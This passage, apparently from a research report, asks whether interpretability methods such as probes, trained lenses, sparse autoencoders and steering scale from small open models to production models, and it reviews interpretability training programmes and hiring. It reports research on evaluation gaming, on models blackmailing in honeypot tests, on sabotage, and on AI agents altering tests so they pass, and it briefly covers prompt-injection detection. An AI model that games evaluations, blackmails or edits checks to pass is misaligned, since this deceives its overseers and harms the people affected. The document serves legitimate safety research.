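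Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short prompts did badly on long ones, probably because the relevant tokens were diluted by the rest of the text. For example, if a probe averages its score over all tokens, 20 tokens that score 5 give an average of 1 in a 100-token prompt but 0.01 in a 10,000-token document, assuming all other tokens score 0. The team instead designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens, and trained them on more varied text. They also paired the probe with a language model that checks requests more carefully but costs more to run. Google has since put misuse probes into the version of Gemini that it serves to users. The basic method therefore carried over to a larger system, but the simple version failed on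 long inputs, a problem that a researcher could have studied on a small model.

Anthropic used steering to examine a problem with its own safety tests. A model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call the recognition evaluation awareness and the resulting change in behaviour evaluation gaming. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model had become more aware of evaluations during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Sparse autoencoder latents related to evaluations had also become more active.

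The researchers then steered against these latents, and also with vectors made from pairs of sentences, one calling a scenario fiction and the other calling it real. Sonnet 4.5 became less likely to mention that it might be in a test. In some honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, it also became more likely to take misaligned actions, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). The rate of misalignment rose from zero without steering to roughly 8 percent with it.

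That increase may show how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or steering may have disturbed the model in some other way. Steering with vectors unrelated to evaluations can help researchers tell these explanations apart. A later Claude system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that random control vectors had much smaller effects. For that model, Anthropic also used an activation oracle to look for awareness of being tested that the model didn't put into words. In a test where the model could blackmail someone, the oracle detected very high rates of this unspoken awareness, and steering reduced them substantially.

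The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) repeated the steering experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and the controls worked much less well. According to Smith's AI-generated summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a control made from a pair of sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector aimed at evaluation awareness. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it didn't blackmail anyone and often said that it was in an evaluation.

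A vector about bookshelves shouldn't affect blackmail. If it does, a change in the blackmail rate is weak evidence that steering has removed a model's awareness of the test. The institute's team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real evaluation gaming. The controls may also not be comparable, because a random direction might disturb a model less than the difference between two real sentences, which lies along directions the model uses. A repeat of the experiment should probably include both kinds of control.

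Steering looks similarly unpredictable in experiments on other open models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered three open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness. The size and direction of the resulting change in behaviour depended on the model and the task.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. AxBench used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a model a hundred times larger. Many results that favor interpretability methods have the same limitation.

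### Trained lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model

The logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer, needs no training, but its predictions are often poor because middle layers don't arrange information in the same way as the last one. A trained lens first passes the activation $h$ through a learned translator, which consists of a matrix $L$ and a bias $b$:

$$Q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(L h + b)\big)$$

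Here $W_U$ is the model's own final matrix and $\mathrm{norm}$ is its final normalization. Training adjusts $L$ and $b$ to bring the lens's prediction $Q$ close to the model's final prediction. Unlike training a probe, this needs no labelled examples, and the same lens can be used in many experiments.

For a model of width $d$, the matrix $L$ has $d \times d$ entries, so doubling the width makes each lens four times as large. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, put the largest models with trained lenses before theirs at about 20 billion parameters. Their system, OmniLens, restricts the matrix to the form

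$$L = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged. $B$ starts at zero, so every lens starts out as a logit lens and training adds a correction to it. The correction has $2dr$ parameters instead of $d^2$, and its size now grows in proportion to the width. This table shows the parameters in one lens with $r = 64$, the setting that the team recommends:

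| Model | Width | Full translator | OmniLens translator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.59 million | 0.10 million | 6 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 67 million | 1.1 million | 64 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 268 million | 2.1 million | 127 times |

The trick saves few parameters on GPT-2 small, where it isn't needed, and the most on the widest models. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, six for each of its 80 layers plus two others. These read attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream. Together they have about half a billion parameters, while full translators would have had 32 billion, nearly half as many as the model.

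The team chose $r = 64$ by testing nine values on GPT-2 small. The rank-64 lens picked the same top token as a full lens 88.8 percent of the time at the last layer but only 56.7 percent at the first, so the recommended setting is less reliable for studying early layers. Training a full lens and then shrinking it did not work. Cutting a trained translator down to rank 64 raised its error at the last layer by 54 percent, whereas a translator trained at that size from the start came within 7 percent of the full one. Training at full size and training at rank 64 find different solutions that predict almost equally well.

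The team couldn't train a full lens on the 70-billion-parameter model, so they had none to compare with. The choice of 64 for that model rests on evidence from GPT-2 small and an 8-billion-parameter model, and on the finished lenses having proved useful.

Training also takes a lot of memory because, for every token and every lens, the usual loss compares two probability distributions over the model's whole vocabulary. OmniLens can instead compare only the few hundred most likely tokens and a random sample of the others, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. On GPT-2 small, this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 8.2 GB. Leaving out the random sample cut it to under 5 GB but made the lenses for early layers noticeably worse. The smaller translators, rather than this saving, made the 70-billion-parameter project possible, because the full comparison would also have fitted in memory.

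Pettyjohn and colleagues also trained 126 lenses on Llama 3.1 405B for eight steps, using 96 GPUs. This showed that the code runs at that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce useful lenses.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders take far more compute than probes or lenses, so it matters more whether they can do anything those methods can't. In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had released Gemma Scope published disappointing results on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The task included kinds of prompt absent from the training data, such as jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's refusals.

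The team compared an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a probe that could use only a few latents from a dictionary. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single latent was too weak to fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new ones.

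The dictionary seemed to be losing information, since an ordinary probe trained on its reconstructions instead of the real activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as one tool among several and found them helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

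This was one task on one small model, but there is little reason to expect lost information to be less of a problem on larger models. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet also left part of the activations unexplained, and that part may contain a concept that matters for safety.

The best reply came from a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe trained on labelled examples of harmful prompts has an obvious advantage when researchers already know what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder is more useful when they don't. The work on Sonnet 4.5 fits this argument well, because researchers could see that evaluation-related latents had become more active during training without having built a probe for each concept in advance. Once they knew about the problem, they also derived steering vectors from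 pairs of sentences.

Some people also use dictionaries to detect known concepts. Goodfire lists an October 2025 report on autoencoder probes that detect personal information in production at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer. Their deployment suggests that they worked well enough for the job, but ordinary probes might have too. The fairest test would compare both kinds on the same prompts, with equal effort spent tuning each.

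### Reading neurons instead

The return to neurons in late 2026 challenges dictionaries more directly. Results from Cammarata and from Shone and Dunlap suggest that most neurons in the open models they studied have one main function. If the same is true of larger models, researchers could study a new model without first training anything.

This would help most where the fewest dictionaries exist. Llama 3.3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons, with 28,672 in each of its 80 layers. The only well-known public dictionary for that model covers a single layer, but anyone who downloads the weights can examine the neurons in every layer. Studying neurons also avoids errors caused by gaps in a dictionary.

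However, saving all 2.3 million neuron values takes 4.6 MB per token at two bytes each, compared with 1.3 MB for the residual stream at every layer. vLLM-Lens would need code changes to read them, and each neuron would need a label, as each latent does.

There may also be too few neurons to represent every concept separately. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 11.7 million live latents for one layer, about five times the total number of neurons in Llama 3.3 70B, and still had no latents for some London boroughs. If most neurons have one main role, rarer concepts must be spread over combinations of neurons, which dictionaries are designed to find. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers who want to break it down still need a dictionary or something like it.

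Stored dictionaries such as Gemma Scope would still have some use, since their latents describe the models they came from. But there would be much less reason to store petabytes of dictionaries, one for every layer of the next model, at least for tracing computations through MLPs.

Much of the steering that people do with latents may also be possible with neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* tries this on Gemma 2 2B with TransformerLens. The method compares neuron activations on two prompts, multiplies each difference by a gradient to estimate its effect on the answer, and tests the best candidates by changing them. The estimates worked well for picking out neurons but overestimated the effect of large changes. The post calls the work exploratory and covers only one model and a few types of prompt.

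### Behaviour seen only in the largest models

A finding can also fail to carry over because small models don't show the behaviour being studied. Evaluation gaming may be an example, and it has practical consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

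Read and colleagues (2026), on the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, tested open-weight models on a set of honeypots. GLM-5 showed signs of evaluation gaming. In the blackmail scenario, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 said in roughly a quarter of its answers that it might be in a test, but it was about equally likely to blackmail someone whether or not it said so. Read and colleagues didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models.

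Smaller models seem to represent the difference between a test and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that linear probes can separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction even in Llama 3.1 8B that detects test framing with a score of about 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The direction didn't detect sabotage, meaning deliberately doing badly on a test.

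Earlier research cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that awareness of being evaluated grows with model size across several families of open models. The paper also cites Devbunova (2026), who warns that a probe may be responding to the format of the prompts. If all the tests in a dataset are multiple-choice and the real conversations aren't, a probe can separate them perfectly even if the model has no representation of being tested.

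These results suggest that a model with 8 billion parameters may distinguish tests from real use to some extent, but clear changes in behaviour have so far appeared only in much larger models. A researcher who studied only the small model could therefore conclude from probes that the phenomenon exists at every size, or from behaviour that it doesn't exist.

Size may not be the cause, though. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 are also newer than many of the smaller models, and their developers trained them differently. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the open-weight models it ran on similar scenarios. Awareness also depended on how plausible the task was, and it disappeared even in capable models when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking. A good test of size would use one family of models with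 similar training, as Hanna and Ameisen did for planning in Qwen3, but their largest model was far smaller than the ones in which Read and colleagues saw these behaviours.

### Findings that held up at larger sizes

Other results have held in much larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark could read the locations of places from the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers have found an intermediate "Texas" step before it answers "Austin", both in open models and in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

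Pettyjohn and colleagues used their lenses to repeat three more experiments. One tested memory injection, a technique that Sakarvadia and colleagues had developed on GPT-2 models. Language models often fail at questions that need two facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director when the question names only the film. Sakarvadia and colleagues ran one prompt that named the intermediate person (here, the director) and one that didn't. They then added the difference between the activations to the residual stream while the model answered the prompt without the name.

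The injection still works on larger Llama models, making the correct answer 6.6 times as probable in the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.1 times as probable in the 70-billion-parameter one. The lens helps choose the layer but isn't part of the injection itself. In a test with unusually strong injections on the 70-billion-parameter model, the layer OmniLens chose gave 82 percent of the best possible gain, compared with 66 percent for always injecting at the last layer.

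A second experiment used the lenses to detect prompt injections by looking for unusual patterns in the layer-by-layer predictions. The assumption was that an attack disturbs the middle layers before it changes the output. On five tasks where an earlier study had reported near-perfect detection, OmniLens scored 0.997 on average at every model size, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored lower on harder tasks. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it reached 0.80 on the 70-billion-parameter model, which is better than the logit lens's 0.68 but would still produce many false alarms or missed attacks.

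The results of the third experiment, on toxic language, carried over only partly. In GPT-2, a small number of attention heads account for much of the toxic content that a lens can detect. Pettyjohn and colleagues found the same concentration in an 8-billion-parameter model, where the top five heads accounted for about 35 percent of it. When they also changed other parts of each layer, the most effective places to reduce toxicity were outside the attention heads in both models, but the places differed between the two.

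In the 8-billion-parameter model, the amount of toxicity detected in a component was a poor guide to where to intervene. The lenses detected the least toxicity in the MLP outputs, but changing those outputs reduced toxicity the most. Changing the MLP inputs, where the lenses detected a lot, increased toxicity. The description of where toxicity shows up therefore held at the larger size, but the best place to intervene was different from GPT-2's.

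### Small models as test beds

Researchers can use small models to set up situations where they know the right answer. Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it were certain that it wasn't being tested, so it is hard to check whether steering has produced that behaviour. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to behave differently in tests. The model learns to add type hints, which state what kind of value each variable holds, to its Python code during evaluations but not in normal use. The researchers can then check whether steering works by counting the type hints the model writes during an evaluation. Steering suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and made it act as it would when deployed.

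*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a similar design but is less favourable to steering. Its model outputs a marker when it is in an evaluation. A line in the prompt saying that the scenario wasn't an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset. A line saying that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can still evaluate a deployed model. Steering vectors worked less well than the prompts.

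Two test beds with known answers thus gave different impressions of the same method, which is a good reason to use several and limits how much any one can show. In both, researchers trained evaluation awareness into the model, and it may be simpler or easier to remove than awareness that arises during a laboratory's normal training. A more capable model may also be less convinced by a prompt that says "this is not an evaluation", so the advantage of prompts over vectors could shrink as models get larger.

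Orgad and colleagues accept that small models and simple tasks are useful for controlled experiments, but warn that the insights may not transfer to realistic settings. For example, many circuit studies cover only the next token, whereas people use models to write long answers. The Gemini probes failed in this way when the inputs became longer.

In the same paper, Orgad and colleagues note that some failures, such as hallucination and bias, persist or even get worse as models grow. They make this point for a different purpose, but it also supports studying small models. If a failure appears at every size, a small model is a sensible place to start, and the main risk is that the details will differ, as they did for toxicity. But a small model without special training may not game evaluations at all, which would leave researchers with nothing to study.

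Researchers can use the largest open-weight models to check results from test beds before anyone relies on those results for a production model. UK AISI cites some of its Model Transparency team's work as an example of safety research that needs open weights. In what is probably the best illustration so far, the team took a method that Anthropic had used on closed models, applied it to GLM-5, which anyone can download, and found that a vector about bookshelves could change the result.

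## Researchers, courses and hiring: did skills carry over?

Someone who moves from studying GPT-2 to a production model may have to leave all their code behind, but they keep what they learned. Skills are harder to trace than code because no repository records them. The best evidence comes from course reports, alumni surveys, biographies and job advertisements.

### The ARENA course

Callum McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, for people who want to do technical AI safety research. The course runs for four to five weeks in London, and its exercises are free online. Twenty-nine people took part in the seventh round, in January and February 2026. They spent one week on interpretability, training a GPT-style model, learning to use TransformerLens, and repeating well-known experiments such as the one with John and Mary. They also worked with probes, steering and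 sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and McDougall, all from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave talks.

ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before and after the course. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average confidence in interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7. They estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken them 3.2 weeks. These are self-assessments made at the end of a course they had greatly enjoyed, and ARENA's report has no test results to compare them with.

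Many more people probably work through the exercises on their own. On 12 August 2026 the course's repository had 1,223 stars and 777 forks, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026). A fork is a user's own copy, so hundreds of people may have at least started the exercises.

McDougall keeps the exercises close to current research. In *New ARENA material* (McDougall, 2026), he added attribution graphs, which students build with their own hooks, backward passes and pruning code before using the circuit-tracer library. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* includes a plan to replace the original Gemma Scope dictionaries in ARENA with the new ones. Students wouldn't need a bigger GPU, because the smallest model in the new release has 270 million parameters.

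The advice on using AI has changed too. ARENA used to recommend that students write the code without AI help, so that they would understand details such as the matrix multiplications in attention. McDougall now leans towards letting AI speed up most of the work, with students choosing which exercises to complete themselves. He warns that AI agents write good first drafts but may later alter a test to make it pass, so he included exercises on how experiments go wrong. In one, students have to explain why a steering experiment failed. That would be useful preparation for a result like the bookshelf vector in GLM-5, even though that model is far larger than any in the course.

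ARENA's topic list for the interpretability week doesn't include splitting a model across GPUs or processing terabytes of activations. Graduates therefore learn to design and check experiments, but not to build the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI needed for their largest dictionaries.

### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows

MATS is a research fellowship in which about 120 people per cohort work with about 100 mentors. Bloom made his GPT-2 dictionaries there in the winter of 2023–24, when 52 percent of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability, according to MATS. The programme also covers other areas of AI safety, and it doesn't break down its published career figures by area.

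In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 percent) responded. Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. One respondent worked on AI capabilities. MATS later heard from two more alumni who did, and two of the three were working on pretraining at Anthropic.

More than half of the alumni didn't respond, and people who had left the field had less reason to. The 78 percent of respondents still doing alignment work were 56 people, out of roughly 157 alumni. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if no nonrespondents were in the field, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

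A late 2025 survey of MATS alumni has 123 respondents but no published response rate, and MATS warns that it over-represents engaged and successful alumni. It is also a poor guide to how many joined laboratories, because its employment categories must overlap. Of the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort, 94 percent are listed as working at an AI safety organization and 100 percent at a frontier laboratory.

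In the same survey, people described what MATS had done for their careers. Better research or technical skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The accompanying analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. That is true if the last three answers are combined, but skills were the most common single answer.

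The Anthropic Fellows programme is a more direct route from open models to a laboratory. Fellows spend four months working with Anthropic mentors, but mainly use open-source models and public APIs. In an advertisement for its mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 80 percent of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40 percent had received a full-time offer. Later in 2026, the company reported that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025, over 65 percent had published work, and over 35 percent of those from past cohorts had joined Anthropic.

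The later percentages don't necessarily mean that results got worse, because some people turn down offers and recent fellows have had less time to publish. Both sets of figures cover all the programme's research areas, including security and AI welfare. The best-known interpretability work from the programme is circuit-tracer, which Hanna and Piotrowski wrote as fellows.

### Careers in both directions

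Nanda left Anthropic, wrote the open-source tool TransformerLens, and then joined Google DeepMind, where he worked on Gemma Scope.

Conmy's public work began with small open models. He lists papers on the circuit behind the John and Mary task and on finding circuits automatically, both from before he worked on Gemma Scope. In 2023, he and McDougall shared first authorship of a paper, co-written with Nanda, that tried to explain a single attention head. Two years later, McDougall and Conmy were the first two names on Gemma Scope 2.

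McDougall kept teaching after he moved to a laboratory. He posted the announcement of Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and the new ARENA exercises two months later. Students on the course therefore learn from someone who trains dictionaries at a larger scale than they can.

Two SAELens developers also went on to work on larger models or in government. Bloom was at Decode Research by January 2025 and later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Tigges went to Goodfire, where he led the study of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model.

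In all these cases the later work is close to the earlier work, so at least some of the skills probably carried over. But these are some of the field's most prominent people, and someone who completed ARENA and then failed to find a job wouldn't appear in an author list.

### What Anthropic has hired for

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions in April 2024. Anthropic's team held 17 of them. When the team had grown to 18, Anthropic was looking for at least five more senior engineers and two managers. It wanted generalists who could build data pipelines, run machine learning experiments and make better use of GPUs. Existing members came from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualization and software engineering, and often switched between research and engineering from day to day.

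Anthropic's job advertisements have since separated the two kinds of work. In 2024, it asked applicants for *Research Engineer, Interpretability* to have significant software experience and a wish to learn more about interpretability. The job included developing methods for reverse-engineering models. In 2025, Anthropic also wanted some experience with empirical AI research for the same role. By March 2026, it had dropped that requirement and described a job that was mostly infrastructure work.

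Applicants for Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* job need a strong research record in any field and must have done some interpretability work, which was still a requirement in July 2026. The listing furthest from these requirements is Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, from August 2026.

| Date | Role | Experience required | Research background | Main work |
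|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Engineer | Significant software engineering | Interest in learning | Tools, experiments and new methods |
| 2025 | Engineer | 5–10 years or more of software | Some empirical AI research | Experiments, workflows and tools |
| March 2026 | Engineer | 5–10 years or more of software | None | Training and inference systems, safety audits |
| July 2026 | Scientist | Strong research record in any field | Some interpretability | Methods, experiments and circuits |
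| August 2026 | Infrastructure engineer | Secure, scalable systems | None | Secure access to model weights, petabytes of data |

For the engineering jobs, experience with TransformerLens or SAELens would be a small advantage at most. The March 2026 advertisement compares training dictionaries to pretraining a language model, with runs that must stay stable across thousands of chips. An engineer who has pretrained language models at that scale is better prepared than someone who has trained dictionaries on one GPU. Engineers also have to keep Anthropic's own inference software, which can edit activations during a run, working under the deadlines of safety audits.

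The open tools matter for the scientist job because it requires interpretability experience. Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models, so nearly everyone who gained that experience outside a laboratory must have used open ones. Without open models and tools, the requirement would exclude most applicants who hadn't already worked at a laboratory.

Scientists also need engineering skills, since everyone on the team writes code. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Sam Zimmerman writes that academics often have too little experience with large codebases, while engineers often need to learn more about machine learning and basic research. He advises academics to fix bugs, add features or write tests for mature open-source projects. They could do this with TransformerLens, but also with a project unrelated to interpretability.

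All of these advertisements come from one company. A smaller team with less specialized roles might still want one person who can do both jobs.

### Three habits in work on production models

Courses and tutorials on small models teach people to test ideas quickly in a notebook, to check explanations by intervening on the model, and to read many examples before naming a latent. Anthropic's researchers do all three on the company's own models.

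Anthropic's researchers used Garçon to control large models from notebooks in 2021, before TransformerLens existed. The company's 2025 engineering job advertisement still lists building Garçon as a typical project and mentions access from a notebook. The 2026 version also lists the project.

Anthropic's researchers also test their explanations with interventions. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was one example, and the 2025 update contains another. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey used an attribution graph to form a hypothesis about the wording of one of Haiku's refusals. They then suppressed two groups of latents in turn, and the wording changed in ways that supported the hypothesis. The graph didn't explain why Haiku had refused, because much of the influence came from the part of the computation that the transcoder didn't capture.

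Chen and Lindsey's work also shows why people should read varied examples. Two latents appeared to respond to a narrow topic, but only because the public dataset behind their dashboards contained too few kinds of text. When the researchers wrote their own prompts, one of the latents responded just as strongly to usernames, code and an emoji. Bloom had given a similar warning about dashboards for GPT-2 small, so people need this skill with both small and larger models.

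### Would they have been hired anyway?

Laboratories may have hired the people who learn these tools anyway. ARENA selects applicants for programming ability and likelihood of pursuing AI safety, which employers also look for. It had about 370 applicants for 30 places in early 2026. Three of the 29 participants were already AI safety researchers, and seven had worked as software engineers for at least a year. By the end, four were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and only one of them said this was a direct result of the course.

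MATS is even harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. Many participants are strongly motivated, since 30 percent of surveyed alumni told MATS they would have taken part without a stipend. One alumnus thought the programme had made their outcome somewhat better and brought it forward by more than six months. If that is typical, MATS may more often speed up careers that would have happened anyway than create new ones.

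The Fellows figures are even harder to interpret because Anthropic chooses the fellows, supervises their research and then decides whom to hire. A high hiring rate could mean that fellows learned a lot, or that Anthropic selected well and had four months to assess them.

A fair test would compare accepted applicants with similar applicants who were not accepted, and MATS may already have the data. In an analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did afterwards. Admission near the cut-off therefore involves considerable luck, and the roughly 63 applicants on the 2026 waiting list were probably similar to many of those with offers. MATS could estimate how much difference a place made by following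 both groups for two years.

Such a comparison would measure the effect of the whole programme, including the references and connections that alumni often mentioned. To find out what the tools themselves contributed, an employer could give new hires with and without experience of the tools the same task on a large model, such as explaining a failed steering experiment, and compare the results.
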